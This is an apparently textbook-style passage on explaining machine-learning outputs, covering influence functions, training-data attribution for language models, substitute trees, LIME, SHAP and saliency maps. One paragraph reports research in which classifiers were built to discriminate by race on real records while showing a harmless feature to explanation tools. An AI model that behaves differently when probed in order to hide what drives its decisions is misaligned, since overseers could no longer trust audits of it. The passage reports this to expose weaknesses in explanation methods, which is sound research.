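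One remedy is to add constraints. If $C(\mathbf{x})$ means that an input is possible, the definition becomes

$$\forall \mathbf{x}:\ \Big[C(\mathbf{x})\wedge\bigwedge_{i\in X}(x_i=v_i)\Big]\rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x})=c$$

When constraints rule out some inputs, any set of features that was sufficient before still is, because there are fewer inputs to check, and smaller sets may become sufficient too. Izza and colleagues describe a version of their method that translates the tree into logical rules and can include these constraints. If the constraints are simple if-then rules, like "if over 40, then over 25", finding a minimal sufficient set remains fast.

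Somebody still has to write the rules. This is easy for ages, but nobody can list the combinations of pixels that look like digits. Grammar is in between. A rule that English never has two articles in a row would remove many impossible contexts for the tagger, but the tagger also receives text with typing errors, and its own earlier mistakes can produce sequences that no grammar allows. If a rule excludes an input that the program later receives, the explanation is false for that input.

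Another remedy is to require that the label stay the same with high probability instead of always. A set $X$ is then good enough if

$$\Pr\big[\kappa(\mathbf{x})=c \,\big|\, x_i=v_i \text{ for all } i\in X\big]\ \geq\ \delta$$

for some threshold $\delta$ such as 0.95. Rare inputs no longer force extra features into the explanation. Izza and colleagues mention early results of this kind for decision trees.

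When an explanation only has to make the output probable enough, adding a true fact about the input can make it worse. For example, the "or" of four binary features is 1 for 15 of the 16 possible inputs. If all inputs are equally likely and the threshold is 0.9, the empty set is enough to explain the output for (0,0,0,1). Fixing the first feature at 0 lowers the probability from 15/16 to 7/8, which is below the threshold. An ordinary sufficient reason stays sufficient when features are added, and the method of dropping one feature at a time relies on this. With probabilities, the method can stop at a set from which no single feature can be dropped, even though dropping several at once would work.

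The probability also depends on which inputs one considers likely. Treating all combinations as equally likely means using random images again. For a memory-based learner, the stored cases are a better choice because they are a sample of real inputs. The program could select the stored cases that share the chosen values, classify each with that case removed from memory, and print how many received the same label as the input. For "man", it might report that the tagger labels 97% of stored noun-or-verb words after a pronoun as verbs. The estimate needs enough cases that share those values, so it works well for a pronoun but poorly for a rare combination of words.

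## Tracing a neural network's output to training examples

Unlike a memory-based learner, a neural network uses its training examples only during training. Each example slightly changes the network's parameters (billions of numbers in a large network). After training, the network computes its outputs from these parameters alone, so deleting the training data would not change any output.

A neural network doesn't consult training examples when it produces an answer, so nobody can look up which ones it used. Researchers can still look for examples that produce similar activity inside the network, examples whose absence from training would have changed the answer, or examples that contain the same words as the answer. They use different methods for each, and these often pick different examples. With a neural network, the exact test of deleting an example and seeing whether the output changes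 requires retraining. That is practical only for small networks or short stretches of training, and researchers use those results to check the methods that need less computation.

### Nearest cases by internal activations

A network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activations, and the last layer produces the scores for the possible labels. To find similar training cases, a program runs each of them through the trained network once and saves the activations at a chosen layer. It then does the same with the new input and lists the training cases at the smallest distance. If $f(x)$ is the list of activations for input $x$, the usual distance to training case $x_i$ is

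$$d(x,x_i)=\lVert f(x)-f(x_i)\rVert$$

In 1999, Caruana and colleagues proposed tracing a neural network's output to training examples, to give case-based explanations for programs that don't reason from cases. Papernot and McDaniel's deep nearest neighbours, from 2018, searches for neighbours at every layer of the network and takes the label from those it finds. The prediction is less credible when the neighbours' labels conflict. In 2019, Kenny and Keane described twin systems, in which a network chooses the label and a nearest-neighbour program with the same training data supplies the cases. The program weights each feature by how much it contributed to the network's output. A twin system's report looks just like a list of neighbours from TiMBL, but the label doesn't come from a vote among the listed cases.

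The list also depends on how the program measures distance. *LEAFAGE* (Adhikari, Tax and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a classifier that labels houses as high or low in value. The classifier receives a house's floor area and age, but only the area affects its decision. Measuring distance by area alone gives a different nearest stored house than measuring it by both features, and a better precedent for this classifier.

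Their method needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. It finds the nearest training case to which the classifier gives another label, collects cases of both labels around it, and fits a straight boundary between them. The coefficients $w$ of that boundary show which features matter locally, and the distance from the input $z$ to a training case $t$ becomes

$$b(t)=\lvert w^{\top}t-w^{\top}z\rvert\cdot\lVert t-z\rVert$$

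The first factor counts only differences that matter to the local boundary, and the second favours cases that are close in the ordinary sense. A house with the same area would be at distance zero regardless of its age.

This method works only as well as the straight boundary fits the classifier near the input. Adhikari and colleagues measured that fit by comparing the boundary's scores with the classifier's outputs, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. None of the six classifiers they tried was a neural network. For the linear ones, the average was never below 96. For a classifier that copies the label of the single nearest stored case, the average ranged from 60.3 to 99.9, depending on the data. Showing the stored case whose label was copied would have explained that classifier's decisions exactly.

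Hanawa and colleagues proposed tests for similarity measures in 2021. One test replaces the network's parameters with random ones and repeats the search. If the same cases come up, they reflect the data rather than what the network learned. Another test checks whether the nearest case has the same label as the prediction. The measure that did best overall compared the directions in which two examples would move the parameters during training, and did not use activations.

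More recently, in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an existing language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on documents about invented facts, such as new functions that always return a certain value. These facts appear nowhere else, so the model's right answers must come from the documents that state them. Comparing activations at the last token in the final layer also did poorly here, failing to find those documents reliably in every setting. Another layer or position might have done better, but someone explaining a real answer has no list of true sources to help choose which layer or position to use.

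### Language models that use their neighbours

In some language models, the nearest cases do enter the output. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, took a trained network and ran it over its 103 million tokens of training text. For every position, they stored the activations together with the word that came next. To predict a word, their program retrieves the 1,024 nearest stored positions, and each one votes for its own next word with a weight that shrinks with distance:

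$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\sum_{i\,:\,y_i=y}\exp\big(-d(x,x_i)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the squared distance between activations. The program then mixes this vote with the network's own prediction:

$$p(y\mid x)=\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x)$$

The best $\lambda$ on this text was 0.25, so the retrieved neighbours account for a quarter of the total probability, but they can account for much more of the probability of a particular word. One test passage, about a New Zealand rugby team that toured in 1888–89, breaks off after "a significant impact on the", and the correct next word is "development". The network alone gave this word a probability of 0.124. The neighbours gave it 0.998, almost all of it from one sentence about the lasting impact of the team's captain. Mixing the two gives 0.25 × 0.998 + 0.75 × 0.124 = 0.34, nearly three quarters of which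 comes from the neighbours.

Showing that sentence to a reader faithfully explains the neighbours' contribution. The remaining 0.09 comes from the parameters, and no list of cases explains it. The network also trained on that sentence, so deleting it from the store would remove its vote but not its effect on the parameters.

The votes also show when there is no strong precedent. Khandelwal and colleagues print four neighbours for a passage about a mushroom that ends "In age, it". The neighbours vote for "develops", "generally", "has" and "can", with weights between 0.018 and 0.031. Someone shown only the "develops" case would think the evidence was much stronger than it was.

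The nearest cases depend on where in the network the program takes the activations. Khandelwal and colleagues compared several points within the final layer. The table gives the perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

| Activations used to find neighbours | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 17.96 |
| Input to the self-attention step, before normalising | 17.14 |
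| Input to the self-attention step, after normalising | 16.76 |
| Input to the feedforward step, before normalising | 17.06 |
| Input to the feedforward step, after normalising | 16.06 |
| Output of the layer | 17.07 |

Self-attention combines information from different words, and the feedforward step then processes each position separately. The network and the stored text are the same in every row, so the differences come from which positions count as near and how near they are. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that the feedforward step may concentrate on predicting the next word, while self-attention does more to represent the input. If so, a search before the feedforward step finds contexts with a similar meaning, and a search after it finds contexts with a similar continuation. A reader needs to know which kind of similarity the list reflects.

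Their paper cites the 1996 tagger as an earlier use of nearest neighbours and argues that learned activations measure similarity much better. The evidence for this is good, since mixing the network with nearest neighbours improved perplexity by 1.9, while mixing it with a model that matches exact word sequences improved it by only 0.2. But the explanation is harder to check than the tagger's, because the distances compare 1,024 unnamed numbers instead of four named features. The program also searches only 32 of 4,096 clusters to save time, so it can miss a nearer case.

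### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how much an output would change if a training example had less weight. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s for small linear models. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to modern machine learning.

Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$, a number that measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ predicts it. Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ with the lowest average loss over $n$ examples. At that point, the gradient of the average loss is zero, so no small change in the parameters would improve it. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. This adds a push of $\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, and the parameters shift by some amount $\Delta$ until everything balances again:

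$$H\Delta+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\approx 0$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how steeply the average loss rises in each direction. It therefore measures how strongly the training data as a whole resist the shift. Solving for $\Delta$ and multiplying by the gradient of the loss on the test input gives the influence of $z$ on that prediction:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

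Removing $z$ is the same as setting $\epsilon=-1/n$, so the test loss should change by about $-\mathcal{I}/n$. If this change is positive, the example was helping, because the prediction gets worse without it. The sign convention varies between papers. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that the model would be less confident without the example.

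For instance, suppose the whole model is a single number, fitted to the data 2, 4 and 9 by minimising half the squared error. The best fit is the mean, 5. According to the formula, removing the 9 should lower the mean by 4/3, or 1.33, but it actually falls by 2, to 3. The estimate is poor because the formula is accurate only for tiny changes, and the 9 was a third of the data. With 1,000 numbers instead of three, the error would be 0.1%.

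Koh and Liang checked their estimates by removing training examples and retraining. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. They then tested a neural network with 2,616 parameters that had not fully converged, which breaks the assumptions behind the formula. For the 100 most influential examples, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86, where 1 would be perfect.

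A training example's influence on an output can differ sharply from its similarity to the input. In a classifier that separates 1s from 7s, Koh and Liang found that training on one image of a 7 made the model less sure that another 7 was a 7. A list of similar cases with the same label might well include that image as support for the classification.

They also compared two classifiers of dogs and fish that both labelled the same fish correctly. One was a support vector machine, which behaved much like a nearest-neighbour classifier. Nearby training images of fish mostly helped its prediction, nearby dogs mostly hurt it, and distant images had almost no influence. The other was a large neural network with only its top layer trained on these images. For this network, some of the most helpful training images were dogs that differed greatly from the fish. An image of a dog can help the network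 learn what is not a fish, but a search for similar cases with the predicted label would never return that image.

In another experiment, Koh and Liang used influence scores to find the source of a model's errors. They took records of 20,000 diabetic patients and removed 20 of the 24 children, leaving four, of whom three had returned to hospital within 30 days. A linear model trained on the remaining records wrongly labelled many children in the test set. The cause was not obvious from the model's coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. However, when Koh and Liang computed influence scores for one wrongly labelled child, the four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

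### Following the gradients through training

Inverting the Hessian is impractical for a large network, so some methods avoid it. Gradient tracing, or TracIn, uses copies of the network saved during training. If the network takes a step of size $\eta$ to reduce the loss on example $z$, the loss on a test input falls by about $\eta$ times the product of the two gradients. Adding this up over the saved copies $\theta_t$ gives the score:

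$$\text{score}(z,z_{\text{test}})=\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

The score is high when training on the example and training on the test input would push the parameters the same way. It describes steps that the network took, or at least steps near the saved copies, but doesn't account for later examples, which may have reinforced or undone those steps. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, consider methods of this kind useful for interpreting predictions, but point out that, unlike influence functions, they don't estimate the effect of leaving an example out.

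### Estimates that fail in deeper networks

Basu and colleagues tested whether influence functions still work in networks larger than the one with 2,616 parameters. For each network, they took the test image with the highest loss, found the 40 training images estimated to influence it most, and retrained the network without each one in turn. The table lists the rank correlation between estimated and actual influence for each network, from shallowest to deepest.

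| Network | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Results also varied with the test image. For a photograph with a middling loss, ResNet50's correlation was only 0.09. The training settings mattered too, though not in a consistent direction. Dropping weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, lowered the correlation from 0.97 to 0.51 on a small dataset of iris flowers but raised it from 0.42 to 0.69 for ResNet18 on the photographs.

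With the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, every correlation was below 0.15, but the retraining results were also unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the full model a little longer on all the images, the loss on one test image changed by 0.679, which could easily exceed the effect of removing a single training image. They suggest removing groups of examples instead. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the experiments and validation methods behind such findings and considered the reason for the fragility still unclear.

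*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) argues that the usual estimates approximate how the trained network would change if it were adjusted to fit one example less well while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to what they were. On this view, retraining from scratch is the wrong comparison because it can produce quite different parameters, which the formula can't predict.

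This does more to justify the calculation than to justify using it as an explanation. People who ask which examples led to an output usually want to know what the network would have produced if it had been trained without them, and a small adjustment to the finished network doesn't show that. The effect of such an adjustment may still be what they need if they plan to edit the network instead of retraining it.

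Chance adds another complication. Training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different networks. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate the error this causes from the error of the estimate. If $f$ is the true output after retraining on changed data and $\hat f$ is the prediction of it, then averaged over runs

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]$$

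A better method can reduce the first term. The second is random variation between training runs, which the choice of examples can't explain. Older methods therefore aim to predict what an average new network would do. Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the random choices, so that retraining on the same data always gives the same network. The second term is then zero, and it makes sense to ask how an example affected this particular network.

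### Predicting the effect of retraining

With the random choices fixed, the influence of every example is an exact derivative. MAGIC computes it by working backwards through training. It starts from the loss on the output to be explained and calculates how that loss depends on the parameters after the last training step, then after the step before, and so on to the beginning. At each step, it records how much the examples used there affected that loss. This gives every example a score, and the predicted effect of removing a group is the negative of the sum of its scores.

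Ilyas and Engstrom tested this by retraining repeatedly, each time leaving out a different random 1% of the training data. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97, while two leading older methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, did no better than guessing. For a small image network, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the older methods at most 0.25.

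These strong results show that influence on a neural network is a well-defined quantity that a program can calculate. However, the scores get worse when more data is removed, for instance 20%, because the method assumes that effects add up. The method also needs the training process to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, which often requires altering that process. Explaining each output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, while TiMBL can answer the same question with one more search.

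The amount of computation needed may fall. One backward run can process a weighted sum of several outputs, so Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, estimate the influence scores for all the outputs from a small number of well-chosen sums. Their method beat other computationally practical methods on a small image network and a language model with 92 million parameters, but its scores are again estimates.

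Gemma-2B had acquired most of its knowledge before the fine-tuning began. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tried the method on complete training runs. They trained language models with 86 and 152 million parameters from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic, and tried to identify which blocks of text had led the models to learn addition and then multiplication. Over the full run of the smaller model, the backward signal grew by at least 0.4% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than $10^{52}$ over 30,518 steps, and 44.7% of the scores were no longer finite. Limiting the growth produced finite scores, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22, close to chance.

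The method worked well over short stretches of training. When Lee and colleagues started from a saved copy of the larger model and traced only the next 100 steps, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99. In the smaller model, the correlation fell to −0.08 over 400 steps, although the number of examples per step had also changed. Multiplying gradients at a single saved copy, the simplest form of gradient tracing, gave correlations near zero on the same tests.

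We may learn little about an example even from a correct score. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in runs with different random choices or training settings, and the rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations of at most 0.09. If they found that a block helped the model learn to multiply in one run, they could not infer that it would help in the next. A decision tree's path could also change between training runs, but it was visible, whereas here the part that changes is hidden in the order of the training steps.

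The most influential kinds of text varied less between runs than the most influential individual blocks. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts appeared two to two and a half times as often among the most influential blocks as in the training data. But they were equally common among the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, so their frequency shows only that the model was sensitive to them. To find out whether they helped overall, Lee and colleagues deleted each kind completely and continued training. Without worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after deleting the same amount of text at random. Without the arithmetic facts, it solved 126. The worked examples have the same format as the test, so part of what the model learned from them may have been the format.

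*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for large language models corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the data. Anyone who lists the "most influential examples" for a large model should also report how well the influence scores predicted the results of retraining in a comparable setting.

### Evidence lost in the average

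Results on the benchmark of invented facts suggest one reason why the estimates that take less computation fail. Yu and colleagues measured what share of the true source documents each method ranked at the top. When each function had one source document, TRAK found about 90% of them. When each had 50 documents in different wording, TRAK found less than 10%, and EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions reduced TRAK's share to almost zero.

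A document's score normally averages over all its tokens, but only a few tokens may state the fact. The standard loss makes this worse, because its gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident. If the model gives a token probability $p$, then

$$\nabla L_{\text{standard}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

where the log-odds loss is $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A fact that the model has learned well enough to predict with probability 0.99 keeps only 1% of its gradient. The tokens that taught the model the answer are then nearly invisible to the method, while uncertain and irrelevant ones dominate the score.

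In one setting with distracting documents, simple gradient matching found 1% of the sources. Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds loss and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. Either change alone raised the share of sources found to about a third, and together they raised it to 100%.

A document can state a fact without the model having needed it. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, just as no single vote mattered among the 43 for *-tje*. A method that gave each document a low score could therefore be right about its individual influence and still fail this benchmark. For this reason, Yu and colleagues also removed the top-ranked documents from another dataset and retrained the model. Removing the documents TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy on the facts by 8% with the standard loss and by 40% with the log-odds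 loss. For EK-FAC, the drop grew from 30% to 46%. The better rankings did, then, find groups of documents that the answers depended on.

BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query, also found most of the sources of the invented facts. It did well because each invented function had a unique name, which real facts rarely have.

### Matching the output to the training text

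The most direct way to connect a language model's answer with its training data is to search the data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. The largest model's training data consists of 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

The system depends on an index prepared in advance, which lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of what follows it. Finding a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary. Given an answer, the system goes through these steps:

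1. From each position in the answer, it finds the longest run of tokens that occurs word for word in the training data. It discards runs that lie inside longer ones.
2. It keeps the runs that are least likely by chance, judged by multiplying the frequencies of their tokens. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run, chosen at random if there are more.
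4. It merges overlapping runs and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how many words they share with the question and answer as a whole, using BM25.

In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the system found web pages with the same words. In another, OLMo solved a competition math problem, and one step of its solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, appeared word for word in the training data.

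Every phrase the search displays appears in the training data, and a user can open the document and judge whether it is reliable. The documents may not be closely relevant, however. A language model rated their relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, giving the top document an average of 1.82 and the top five an average of 1.50.

Liu and colleagues warn that the documents should not be interpreted "as having a causal effect on the LM output". The system searches only after the model has answered, and the model might have written the same phrase without the displayed document, especially if hundreds of others contain it and the system picked ten at random. In the mathematics example, OLMo may have memorised that line, or it may have learned the general method from thousands of other calculations and used it to calculate 210. The match fits both explanations equally well. Only retraining the model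 without the matching documents could show which is right, and that would take far too much computation at this scale.

The search can also miss the documents a model learned from, because the model can learn a fact in one wording and state it in another. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) notes that longer, freer text may combine facts, style and structure from many sources, leaving no single right document to find.

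Renaming variables and functions can be enough to stop exact matching from tracing code reliably. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace, which uses exact matching, on snippets with such changes. It did better than a rival method on seven-token stretches, because these rarely contain a changed name. On stretches of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than the rival on a 100-point measure of how highly the true source is ranked. Each new name breaks the match and leaves short fragments that many unrelated programs share.

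## Substitute trees, feature scores and written reasoning for neural networks

A neural network computes its output through a long series of multiplications and additions, so it has no decision-tree path to print. A program could record every calculation, but nobody could read the record. Later methods give a shorter explanation, which may be a small tree that copies the network's answers, a score for each feature, a diagram of some internal steps, or the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. Any of these can look much like a decision-tree path, but some have little to do with the computation that produced the answer.

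### Growing a tree from a network's answers

*Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes TREPAN, a program that grows a decision tree to imitate a trained network. TREPAN relabels the training cases with the network's answers so that the tree copies the network's mistakes too. It also generates new inputs and labels them the same way. With these added, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each test, whereas an ordinary tree-building program has fewer cases to work with as the tree gets deeper.

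TREPAN makes up an input by drawing a random value for each feature from the training data, so that the input satisfies the tests on the path so far. Because it draws each feature separately, some inputs combine values that never occur together. Parts of the tree may therefore describe how the network treats inputs that no user will enter.

TREPAN chooses which node $n$ to split next by calculating

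$$f(n)=\text{reach}(n)\times\big(1-\text{fidelity}(n)\big)$$

where $\text{reach}(n)$ is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and $\text{fidelity}(n)$ is the share of those that the tree labels as the network does. A node that receives 20% of inputs and agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.02. A node that receives only 5% but agrees on half of them scores 0.025, so TREPAN splits that one first. Its tests can take the form "at least two of these three conditions hold", which makes the tree smaller but each test longer.

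Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 tests. They measured fidelity as the percentage of fresh test cases to which the tree and the network gave the same label.

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA where the copying of a gene starts) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
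| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Party of a member of Congress, from votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the trees C4.5 grew directly from the data, and usually smaller. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN needed 10 tests on average and C4.5 needed 155.

One can also calculate from the figures how many of the network's mistakes the trees copied, because when there are only two labels, a tree and a network that are both wrong must agree. In the voting task, both were wrong on about 6.5% of cases, which is more than four fifths of the network's errors. In the promoter task, both were wrong on about 3.8% of cases, or two fifths of the network's errors. For the other three fifths, the tree's path leads to the correct label, so it can't explain why the network was wrong.

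### The right label for the wrong reason

Disagreements like these are easy to catch, because a program can compare the two labels before it prints the path. It is harder to notice when a tree agrees with the network for a different reason. Suppose a network labels words that can be nouns or verbs, and answers "verb" exactly when the word before is a pronoun. The substitute tree has a single test, which is whether the next word is an article. These are invented results for 100 test cases:

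| Pronoun before | Article after | Cases | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 48 | verb | verb |
| no | no | 47 | noun | noun |
| yes | no | 3 | verb | noun |
| no | yes | 2 | noun | verb |

The tree agrees with the network on 95 of the 100 cases. For *they man the boats*, it gives the network's label and the reason "followed by an article". That reason is wrong, as it is for all 48 cases in the first row. Replacing the article would leave the network's output as "verb", while replacing the pronoun would change it to "noun". The agreement is high only because the two clues usually occur together.

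High average agreement can also hide a leaf where the tree often disagrees with the network. If 10% of inputs reach a leaf where the two agree only half the time, and they agree everywhere else, the overall figure is still 95%. TREPAN already estimates the agreement at each node, so it could print that figure beside the path. Readers could then spot a leaf with low agreement, but they still couldn't detect the wrong clue, because the leaf for "followed by an article" agrees with the network in 48 of 50 cases.

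Craven and Shavlik point out that TREPAN could also copy a nearest-neighbour classifier. IGTree already approximates one, IB1-IG. If a user reads IGTree's path as an explanation of IB1-IG's decision, the path is an after-the-fact explanation.

### Closer copies

Most successors to TREPAN were designed to produce a smaller tree or one that agrees more closely with the network. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) describes one version that removes unimportant inputs from the network before growing the tree, and another that uses TREPAN's sampling method to grow a CART tree. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) describes DecText, which handles continuous features and is designed to keep the tree small while maintaining high agreement. It also covers Frosst and Hinton's soft decision tree, whose filter at each node a reader can examine from the root to the leaf.

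Developers can also train the network to be easier for a small tree to match. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) does this by adding a penalty during training. All but one of the scores for agreement between the tree and the network were at least 0.90, and in most cases the penalty both raised agreement and shortened the tree's average path.

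*NN2Rules* (2022) converts a whole network into a list of rules that, by design, agrees with the network on every input. In the example above, an exact copy would have to mention the pronoun, because a test for the article gives the wrong answer whenever the two clues point to different labels. Every rule in an exact list is also a sufficient reason for its label. But the full list can be long, and a shorter version that keeps only some of the rules is no longer guaranteed to match the network, though on most of the datasets it still agreed with the network more often than TREPAN did.

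Even if the rules give the same label as the network for every input, that doesn't make them a record of the network's steps. Similarly, a tree's path doesn't record how a search of stored cases reached its labels, even if the tree gives the same ones.

### LIME and SHAP

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains one output at a time. It makes many altered versions of the input, for instance by deleting words at random, and gets the classifier's score $f(z)$ for each version $z$. It then fits a simple linear model $g$ by minimising

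$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2$$

where the weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for versions closer to the original. The explanation consists of the few features with the largest coefficients in $g$.

In one example, a classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. Anyone can check this by deleting the words and rerunning the classifier. But as with LEAFAGE, the scores are only as accurate as the straight-line approximation. They also depend on how quickly the weights fall with distance, and can differ between runs because the alterations are random.

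SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), divides the output among the features with a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing winnings among players. It starts from the classifier's average output, reveals the input's feature values one at a time, and credits each feature with the change it causes. Since the credit depends on the order, SHAP averages over all orders. For $n$ features in a set $N$, the score of feature $i$ is

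$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the average output when the features in $S$ have the input's values and the others take values from a set of reference cases. The scores always add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output.

A tree with two features is small enough to work through by hand. It might test the next word first and return "verb" if that word is an article. Otherwise it tests the word before, and returns "verb" for a pronoun and "noun" for anything else. If "verb" counts as 1 and "noun" as 0, and each clue is present in half of the reference cases, independently of the other, then three of the four equally likely combinations give "verb" and the average output is 0.75.

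In *please man the boats*, there is an article after "man" but no pronoun before it. Revealing the article first raises the average from 0.75 to 1, and revealing the missing pronoun then changes nothing. Revealing the missing pronoun first lowers the average from 0.75 to 0.5, and revealing the article then raises it to 1. The article's score is therefore (0.25 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.375, and the missing pronoun's is (0 − 0.25) / 2 = −0.125. The same calculation gives the other rows.

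| Input | Path | Score for the word after | Score for the word before |
|---|---|---|---|
| *they man the boats* | article after: verb | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| *please man the boats* | article after: verb | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| *they man lifeboats* | no article after, pronoun before: verb | −0.125 | 0.375 |
| *a man slept* | no article after, no pronoun before: noun | −0.375 | −0.375 |

SHAP gives the pronoun and the article equal credit for *they man the boats*, although the program reads only the article. For *please man the boats*, it counts the missing pronoun against "verb", although the program never checked for one. A tree that tested the pronoun first would have different paths but the same scores, because scores defined this way depend only on which output each input gets. The scores in the first row are small even though either clue alone would have been enough, so a low score doesn't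 mean a feature is weak evidence.

A feature's score also depends on the reference cases. If articles followed the word in only 10% of them, the article's score in *please man the boats* would rise from 0.375 to 0.675, even if the tree and the sentence stayed the same.

SHAP also needs a rule for filling in the features it has not yet revealed. The choice of rule changes the scores for the network that uses only the pronoun, with the 100 test cases as reference. If SHAP draws the missing values without regard to the known ones, the article scores zero in *they man the boats* and the pronoun scores 0.49. If SHAP fills in values that usually accompany the known ones, the article scores 0.225 and the pronoun 0.265, so nearly half the credit goes to a word the network does not use, much as in the substitute tree's explanation. But the second rule keeps the filled-in sentences realistic, so choosing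 between the rules involves a trade-off.

Classifiers can also be built to deceive LIME and SHAP, because both methods test a model on unrealistic, artificial records. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that decided by race on real records but used a harmless feature whenever a record looked artificial. The explanations often named the harmless feature. More generally, readers most want to predict whether changing a feature would change the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that for moderately complex models, SHAP and similar methods can be no better than guessing at this. A reader can find out directly by changing the feature and running the model again.

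### Saliency maps and random weights

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image according to its estimated importance. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Other methods alter the calculation to produce cleaner maps.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. A good explanation should change when the weights do, as in the similar test for nearest cases. Saliency maps from plain gradients and from a method called Grad-CAM did change. Maps from guided backpropagation barely changed when the upper layers became random. They still outlined the object in the picture, much as an edge detector would without using a network. An outline of a bird looks like a good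 explanation of the label "bird", so judging the maps by eye had not exposed the problem.

Later work explained part of this result and cast doubt on another part. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) showed mathematically that several methods that alter the gradient lose information from the later layers as they work backwards, so their maps can hardly depend on the predicted label. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that some of the 2018 findings reflected the choice of images and tasks. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) found that strongly active parts of the lower layers tend to remain influential after the layers above are randomized, so even a good map should change only partly. They also found that uninformative, noisy maps score very well on the test.

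The test is therefore good evidence against a method whose maps don't change at all, but it can't be used to rank the methods that pass, because a map can change completely and still be wrong both before and after.

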